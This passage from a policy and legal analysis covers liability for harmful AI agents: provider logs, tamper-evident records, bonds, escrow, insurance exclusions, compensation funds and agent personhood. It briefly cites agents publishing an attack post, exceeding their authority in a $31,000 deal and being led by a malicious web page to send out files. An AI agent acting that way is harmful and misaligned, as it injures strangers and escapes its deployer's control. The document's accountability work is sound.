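Using several providers would not have protected MJ Rathbun's deployer from this method. An investigator could have asked each company, and the one whose model read the marker would have had a record. That record might have led only to a reseller of model access, which would then have had to search its own customer list. The record would also have shown only who was running the agent when it read the marker, not whether the same person ordered the attack. The method does not cover self-hosted models.

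The protocol is still a research proposal, and it needs providers to take part. It could also help a government identify a dissident who uses an agent to publish criticism. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies, log those requests in an auditable record and review each match before acting. These safeguards would do little to protect a dissident whose own government decides which bodies are authorised.

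### What a log has to show

Finding the deployer does not establish what happened. A court that wants to know whether a person ordered the harm, or could have prevented it, needs a log with at least the following:

- the full text the model received, including the deployer's messages and the instruction file as it stood at the time
- the model's name and version, and everything it produced
- each tool call, its result and the time
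- the agent's permissions, and who approved which actions
- any alerts, and who received them
- an account or session number that matches the records of other companies

No company normally holds all of this. The model provider may have the model's text inputs and outputs. The agent's software, which often runs on the deployer's own machine, has the tool calls and permissions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the provider of an outside service, such as a booking site, sees only the activity that concerns it. The paper adds that whoever runs the model may choose not to store the data they receive, to protect users' privacy.

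A court often needs two of these records together. A provider's log may show that a model issued a command to publish a post, but only the website's log proves that the post appeared. Matching them is harder if the provider can't tell which requests belong to the same session, as Anthropic often can't with outside customers' agents. But each request includes the record of the session so far, so a single late request may contain most of it.

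A model provider's log might settle whether MJ Rathbun's deployer ordered the attack. If they did so by messaging the agent, the order should appear in the text that the software sent to the model. If no provider has any trace of the post, a person may have written it by hand. But the right company would have to have kept its log for the right hour.

Compaction can destroy this evidence, since it replaces older parts of the record with a summary. To prove that Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction this way, someone would need the text from before and after the summary. Software should therefore save each request as it goes out, somewhere the agent cannot edit it.

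Deployers can alter logs too. To make changes detectable, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which will no longer match if the earlier entry is changed. A deployer could still hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, unless the software regularly sends the latest one to an outsider. Even an unaltered log can be incomplete, because the deployer may have switched off recording for a time.

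Victims have to act quickly, because a provider may delete its records within weeks. In the United States, a federal privacy law prevents email and messaging companies from giving the contents of messages to private litigants unless a sender or recipient consents. How far that law covers model providers is unsettled. Governments have stronger powers to demand records. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The company's logs and alerts are likely to be important evidence on monitoring.

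### When there is no log

Courts have long been willing to assume that evidence a person withholds would have hurt that person's case. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it is in a lawsuit or should expect one. If records are lost because it didn't, and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. The judge can presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them.

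That rule would cover a deployer who wipes the agent's machine after receiving a letter from the victim's lawyer, but not normally one who never kept a log or whose software automatically deleted old entries before anyone complained. The victim usually has to prove the claim, so in those cases missing evidence helps the deployer. Suing the deployer for carelessly failing to keep a log would rarely work either, because the lack of a log seldom causes the original injury.

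Yao's proposal to hold missing records against whoever controlled them would remove this advantage. It should apply only to records that a reasonable deployer would have kept, or it would punish hobbyists for using software that keeps none. The EU's new product liability rules partly do this by presuming a defect if a developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has, so the presumption is little help if the developer never recorded anything. A duty to keep logs is more effective, and the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep them for six months.

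## Escrow, bonds, insurance and claims on the agent's own assets

Finding the deployer of a harmful agent helps the victim only if the deployer can pay. Many deployers are individuals or tiny companies, and an agent with a database password can cause damage worth far more than everything they own. Platforms or legislators could require deployers to set money aside before an agent starts, or to buy insurance. If nobody can find the deployer, the victim may have to claim whatever money the agent itself holds.

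### The judgment-proof problem

The threat of a lawsuit deters people less when the damages could exceed everything they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. They can lose only $30,000, so they take no more care than if the harm were $30,000.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance over a year of destroying a stranger's records, worth $500,000. Precautions costing $3,000 would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall by $7,500, from $10,000 to $2,500, so the precautions are well worth taking.

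Now suppose the deployer has $20,000 and must pay for any harm, whether or not they were careless. The precautions cost $3,000 and make the deployer 1.5 percentage points less likely to lose the $20,000. That reduction is worth $300 to them, so a deployer who thinks only about money won't take the precautions.

The precautions save the deployer money only if 1.5% of what it could lose is more than $3,000, so the victim must be able to collect more than $200,000. If victims can find only 40% of deployers, this threshold rises to $500,000 (3,000 ÷ 0.015 ÷ 0.4). Since $500,000 is the full harm and the most anyone has to pay in compensation, even a very rich deployer would only break even by taking care.

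Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a deployer who takes proper care owes nothing. The precautions then remove the whole 2% risk of a judgment instead of three-quarters of it. The table shows how much a deployer must have at stake before the precautions are worth their cost.

| Rule | Victims find every deployer | Victims find 40% of deployers |
|---|---|---|
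| Deployer pays for any harm | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Deployer pays only if careless | $150,000 | $375,000 |

All four figures are far above $20,000. Many people would take the precautions anyway, out of decency or to protect their reputation, but an anonymous deployer has less of a reputation to protect.

People with few assets may also run agents that nobody should run. If this deployer must pay for any harm and takes no precautions, they can expect to pay $400 a year in damages (2% of $20,000). They would gain from using the agent for a job worth $1,000, even though it causes $10,000 in expected harm.

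They have little reason to buy insurance either. Full cover at a fair price would cost $10,000 a year, and 96% of that would pay for losses above the $20,000 that they themselves could lose.

### Escrow for agreed work

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money until an agreed condition is met. Suppose a bakery hires somebody's agent to build an online ordering page for $800:

1. The bakery and the agent's deployer agree on the work, the deadline, the tests the page must pass, and who will decide any dispute.
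2. The bakery pays $800 to the escrow service, which may be a company or a program on a blockchain.
3. The agent delivers the page.
4. The service pays the deployer when the bakery accepts the page, or when an inspection period ends without an objection. If no page arrives by the deadline, the bakery gets its money back.
5. If the bakery objects in time, the service keeps the money until the chosen arbitrator decides.

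The parties should set the inspection period carefully if either may be away. If it lasts two hours and the page arrives at midnight, the bakery will have paid before anyone there wakes up.

Freelance marketplaces have long held customers' payments in escrow. Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for agents, runs a similar system for jobs that agents do for one another, and the evaluator that approves the work can also be an agent. Escrow protects only people who have made a deal, so it could not have helped Scott Shambaugh, who had no agreement with MJ Rathbun's deployer.

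### Bonds and stakes for harm to strangers

A bond can protect outsiders. American freight brokers, who arrange transport for other companies' goods, must have a $75,000 bond or trust fund, and truckers they fail to pay can claim against it. No general law requires anything similar of people who run AI agents. Werbach's proposal for full registration would require a bond, and a platform could introduce one without waiting for a law:

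1. Before the agent gets access, its deployer deposits cash or pays a surety, a company that promises to meet valid claims and then recovers the money from the deployer.
2. Someone the agent harms files a claim with evidence, such as the platform's log.
3. The deployer gets time to reply, ideally long enough to allow for a flight or a short stay in hospital.
4. If the deployer disputes the claim, an arbitrator or court decides it.
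5. The platform or surety pays the victim, up to the amount of the bond, and the platform suspends the agent until the deployer tops the bond up.
6. After the deployer retires the agent, the bond stays in place for some months in case of late claims.

Staking means posting a bond that software can confiscate automatically. On the Ethereum blockchain, people who help confirm transactions must deposit at least 32 ether, and the system destroys part of the deposit if they sign contradictory records. The penalty can be automatic because a computer can check whether two records conflict, but a computer can't reliably check whether a blog post is defamatory. Destroying the deposit also punishes the offender without compensating anyone.

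Existing staking schemes for AI agents do little for strangers. Olas, a network for running agents on blockchains, requires operators to deposit a bond when they register an agent, but its staking rewards depend mainly on whether the agent stays active. ERC-8004, the standard for listing agents on blockchains, lets people stake money on having checked an agent's work correctly, but it leaves the penalties to whoever builds the checking system.

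Some blockchain systems settle disputes by a vote among holders of a particular token, who may have a financial stake in the result. In March 2025, users of the prediction market Polymarket accused a large token holder of forcing through a false answer about a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users had expected, but gave no refunds. An arbitrator with no stake costs more and is slower, but a victim has more reason to trust the decision.

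The size of the bond is the hardest part of the design. In the example, the deployer would need more than $200,000 at stake, ten times what they have, before the precautions were worth their cost to them. Requiring a cash bond that large would prevent them from running the agent. Even a deployer who had the money would lose $10,000 a year if it could have earned 5% elsewhere, while the precautions reduce expected harm by only $7,500. A surety would be reluctant to help, because it could not recover $200,000 from someone with $20,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude people with few assets from activities they should be able to pursue.

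A platform could instead limit the agent's powers to match the bond. If the database host gave the agent access to only $20,000 worth of records, a $20,000 bond would cover the worst case. The precautions would then prevent only $300 of expected harm, so a deployer would be right not to spend $3,000 on them. This works for money and records, but nobody can cap the harm an agent might do by posting insults on a blog.

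### What insurers covered in 2026

Deployers have good reason to want insurance, because their suppliers accept little of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A small company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. The cap does not apply to other people the agent harms, but they may find it easier to sue the small company than OpenAI.

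Most businesses that use agents rely on general insurance policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and so benefits if other policies look inadequate. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that some people in the industry think such commercial interests may have led to overstated warnings. Li, an actuary with no such product to sell, raises a similar concern about insuring agents, writing that their thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour make losses hard to price.

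Insurers have begun to remove the silent coverage. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. It can exclude bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes libel. A company whose agent published something like MJ Rathbun's post could therefore have no cover. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked.

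Some exclusions go further. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint. The plaintiff could then go unpaid if the defendant has no other money. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

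More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers may choose not to use the exclusions they file for. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. Verisk, ISO's parent company, confirmed in July that it was working on further exclusions specifically for agents.

Cyber insurance is changing less abruptly. QBE and Beazley have introduced lower caps within their policies for some AI losses, including unauthorised use of a customer's AI systems. The broker Assured (2026) thought press coverage of the caps was too negative. Old definitions may cause more trouble, because a policy that covers the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may not cover an agent that went beyond its instructions.

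A few insurers sell policies that expressly cover agents. AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million. Reinsurance News describes a package that combines two kinds of cover. The specialist firm Armilla provides $25 million or more per organisation for AI failures, including the actions of autonomous agents, and the insurer Chaucer provides $10 million for cyberattacks. Since 2018 Munich Re has insured companies that guarantee their AI's performance. Its subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026.

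*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken some position on 461 of the possible pairings. They claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of these, excluded it in 20% and left it unclear in the rest. These figures come from what insurers publish about their products, and Leung and colleagues expect the contracts themselves to provide much less cover.

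There is little evidence of actual payments. CSIS cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who say that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, but it gives no amounts. There appears to be no published case of a specialist policy compensating a stranger harmed by an unattended agent. A $50 million limit is the most an insurer is prepared to risk, and it doesn't indicate how readily the insurer will pay a claim.

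### Whether insurers can see how careful a deployer is

Insurance makes deployers more careful only if the insurer can observe what they do. In the earlier example, an insurer that could check the precautions would charge a fair premium of $2,500 to a deployer who took them and $10,000 to one who didn't. The deployer would then spend $3,000 on precautions to save $7,500 on the premium.

If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way. A fully insured deployer no longer risks even their own $20,000, so the small incentive they had before disappears, a problem economists call moral hazard.

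AIUC tries to solve the problem with AIUC-1, a standard for business agents that it published in 2025 and updates every quarter. AIUC's insurance policies depend on certification against the standard. To be certified, an agent must have particular safeguards and reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every three months. For example, the standard requires filters that check an agent's output against its sources to catch made-up answers.

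Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, contains little technical detail and takes years to revise. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and offers no certificate. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is detailed but deals mainly with cybersecurity. By their account, only AIUC-1 requires minimum test scores. Three of the report's authors disclose that they work for AIUC, and the others take no position on how the standard compares with the alternatives.

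The company that writes the standard also sells the insurance. It loses money when certified agents fail, so it has a reason to make the tests meaningful, but it also has a reason to certify enough customers to grow. Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers helped set up in 1894 to test electrical equipment, is a respectable precedent. But an agent can change more after certification than electrical equipment usually does, because its deployer can switch off its approval step the day after the test.

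Insurers can check some precautions from an agent's settings. One is the "rule of two", which limits an agent to two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and contacting outsiders or making significant changes. An agent with all three might read a malicious web page and send its deployer's files to a stranger. Leung and colleagues found no product that expressly covered this combination, and suggest that deployers remove one of the abilities before looking for insurance.

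To monitor the agent after the policy starts, an insurer would need regular data from the model provider or the agent's software. This would give the insurer records of the deployer's work, and perhaps of other people's messages.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In a study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Customers bought a lot of insurance but did not necessarily become much safer.

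### The case for making deployers insure

*Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, by the law firm Clifford Chance and a SoftBank executive, proposes requiring deployers of certain high-risk AI to buy insurance or pay into a shared compensation fund. If the deployer had followed approved practices, the insurer or fund would pay victims without proof of fault. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the insurance required for nuclear power.

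Compulsory insurance addresses both halves of the judgment-proof problem because it gives the victim somebody solvent to claim from and makes the deployer pay for the risk in advance through the premium. In the example, a careful deployer would pay at least $5,500 a year, with $3,000 going to precautions and $2,500 to the premium. If the agent's work is worth only $4,000, the deployer will give it up. That is the right result because the agent costs more than it earns, even though the usual objection to compulsory insurance is that small deployers couldn't afford it.

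Real premiums would be higher, however, because insurers add their expenses and a margin for uncertainty, which could be large for agents. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. They want insurers to rely on tests of the particular agent instead. Until such tests prove accurate, compulsory insurance would make some worthwhile agents too expensive to use.

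Correlated losses are a more serious obstacle. If 1,000 careful deployers like the one in the example each pay a fair premium of $2,500, the insurer collects $2.5 million a year and expects to pay out the same amount, in about five claims of $500,000. But if all 1,000 agents run on one model, and a faulty update makes them delete records on the same night, the claims come to $500 million, or 200 years of premiums. Three model providers account for over 80% of business use, so insurers can't easily spread this risk.

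Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers should exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including made-up answers. That would protect insurers, but it would also leave deployers without cover for many of the ordinary failures they want to insure against. The exclusion would also lead to disputes, because without good logs, nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the deployer's settings caused a loss.

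A government could cover the extreme cases. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators carry private insurance, the industry jointly funds a second layer, and the federal government backs both. CSIS recommends preparing a similar arrangement for AI, citing a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the nuclear scheme covered only about a hundred reactors, all in known places, whereas agents run in countless businesses and homes. Abraham and Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because a specialist market can develop as it did for cyberattacks.

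Legislators could begin by requiring liability insurance for businesses whose agents handle strangers' money or records. A hobbyist whose agent only sorts their own photographs does not need it. For small deployers in between, the company that hosts the agent could buy a group policy and include the cost in its fee. The host already has some of the information an insurer needs, and one policy for 10,000 customers is cheaper to run than 10,000 policies. But people who run open models on their own computers would have no host to insure them.

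### No-fault compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims when insurance doesn't because nobody can identify an insured deployer. In Britain, motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A fund for agents could raise money through a small levy on model providers and hosting companies, pay victims whose deployer is untraceable or penniless, and recover the money if it later traces the deployer's assets.

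A broader fund would replace lawsuits altogether. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) contrasts such no-fault schemes with ordinary liability and with immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. Injured people receive treatment and part of their lost earnings without proving fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation.

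That scheme covers physical injuries, which doctors can confirm. Agents mostly cause financial loss and damage to records and reputations, which are harder to verify and easier to fake. A dishonest claimant could use an agent to damage their own files and then ask the fund to pay. The fund would therefore need evidence that an agent did the damage and that the claimant wasn't behind it. It would probably also have to cap payments for purely financial loss.

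A flat levy also charges careful and careless deployers the same, so it does nothing to encourage precautions. A fund could instead charge more to hosts whose customers cause more claims, as many workers' compensation schemes do with employers. Clifford Chance concedes that a shared fund would need international coordination, would probably take years to set up, and fits poorly with the American practice of settling such matters in court. A small fund for untraceable deployers would be an easier first step, because it would leave every existing claim in place.

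### Arresting an agent like a ship

An agent that pays its own hosting bills may have money but no owner. Leibo and colleagues compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Under maritime law, people with certain claims, such as for collision damage, can sue the ship itself. A court orders an officer to detain the ship in port, and the owner can free it by providing security for the claim. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

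Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software, as courts arrest ships. The capital is the more promising target. A ship is valuable and can only be in one place, but an agent's software may be free to download, and a copy can keep running on another server after a court stops the first.

Whether an agent's money can be seized depends on who controls it. A court can order a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange to freeze an account, and the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze those too. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet without the secret key. When American prosecutors began a forfeiture case in October 2025 against about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, the government already controlled the coins. If the only copy of an agent's key is on a rented server, the victim needs an order against the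 hosting company before the agent moves the money.

The wallet may also be nearly empty. MJ Rathbun had no known assets, so a right to seize its assets would have been worth nothing to Shambaugh. Lobstar Wilde gave away most of what it had in a single transaction. A host could reduce this risk by requiring any agent that pays its own bills to keep a minimum sum in an account it can't empty, which amounts to a bond.

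### The Roman peculium

Roman law dealt with a related problem under slavery. Enslaved people could not own property, but a master could let one manage and trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The comparison with software extends only to the accounting, because enslaved people were human beings whom the law treated as property.

A trader owed money under a contract could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund. The court deducted what the enslaved person owed the master and added back anything the master had removed in bad faith. The master owed the full debt if he had authorised the particular deal or put the enslaved person in charge of a business that made it. He also had to hand over any benefit he had received from the deal.

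If these rules applied to agents, a deployer who put $5,000 in an agent's account would risk no more than that on contracts they had not authorised. With such an account, Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship, would have lost at most $5,000. The businessman in Switzerland could have protected himself by checking the balance before agreeing. A deployer who emptied the account on learning of the deal would still owe what had been in it.

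A stranger whose database the agent destroys has no chance to check the fund's balance first. Roman law did not limit claims for wrongs such as theft or damage to the amount in the fund. The master had to pay the damages or surrender the wrongdoer to the victim. Surrendering a copy of an agent would compensate nobody, so a modern version should leave deployers fully liable for harm to strangers and limit their liability only for contracts.

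### Limited legal personhood

A legislature could go further and make the agent a legal person, as it does with companies. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate. An agent could have a registered address, own a fund and be sued without a right to vote or any claim to be conscious. According to Clifford Chance, supporters also expect that such an agent could hold its own insurance, which would give victims a definite party to sue.

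Critics object that personhood would shield the people behind the agent. A deployer could deliberately recreate the judgment-proof problem by putting $1,000 into an agent and giving it reckless instructions. Its victims would then have only the $1,000 to share.

A statute granting agents legal personhood could let victims sue the agent and still keep every existing claim against its deployer and developer. If legislators also wanted to limit the deployer's liability, as Werbach proposes, they could require a minimum fund and insurance in return.

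That reply answers the objection but leaves little use for personhood. If the deployer stays fully liable, they gain nothing by registering the agent, and a victim who can find the deployer doesn't need a second defendant with less money. Personhood is mainly useful for agents that have assets and no findable owner, but nobody will register those. It would cover them only if hosting companies and exchanges refused service to unregistered agents, or if courts had the power to act against an unregistered agent.

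Some of this is possible under existing company law. Since 2021, Wyoming has let people form a type of limited liability company that software can manage. The company must have a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that accepts legal papers, so a victim can at least begin a lawsuit.

### The Ooki DAO judgment

An American court has ruled against Ooki DAO, an organisation that was meant to have nobody in charge. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens, while programs on a blockchain do much of the work. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a company that ran software for risky cryptocurrency trading, handed control to the DAO, which later took the name Ooki. One founder had told supporters that this would leave regulators with nobody to give orders to.

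The futures regulator, the CFTC, settled with the company and its two founders in September 2022 for $250,000 and sued the DAO itself. The DAO had no address for the CFTC to send the papers to, so the CFTC posted them in the help chat on the DAO's website and in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this because the DAO's members had evidently seen and discussed the papers. He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people with a common purpose who have not formed a company.

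Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and required its website to be closed. The judgment is a weak precedent because no defendant contested the CFTC's claims, and collecting from a blockchain treasury is harder than winning an order to pay. But the founders had already paid, so handing control to a DAO did not protect them.

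Members may also be liable. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), people who had lost about $1.7 million in a theft from the same trading system sued for negligence. A federal judge in San Diego let the case proceed on the theory that holders of voting tokens were partners in the DAO, which would make them personally liable for its debts.

An ownerless AI agent has no voting members, so a court could not easily treat it as an association or a partnership. A victim could still ask to serve papers through the agent's email address or chat window, as the CFTC did with Ooki. But an agent can't pay a lawyer or provide security unless its software allows it to. Without a statute like the one for ships, the court might also have no defendant to rule against.
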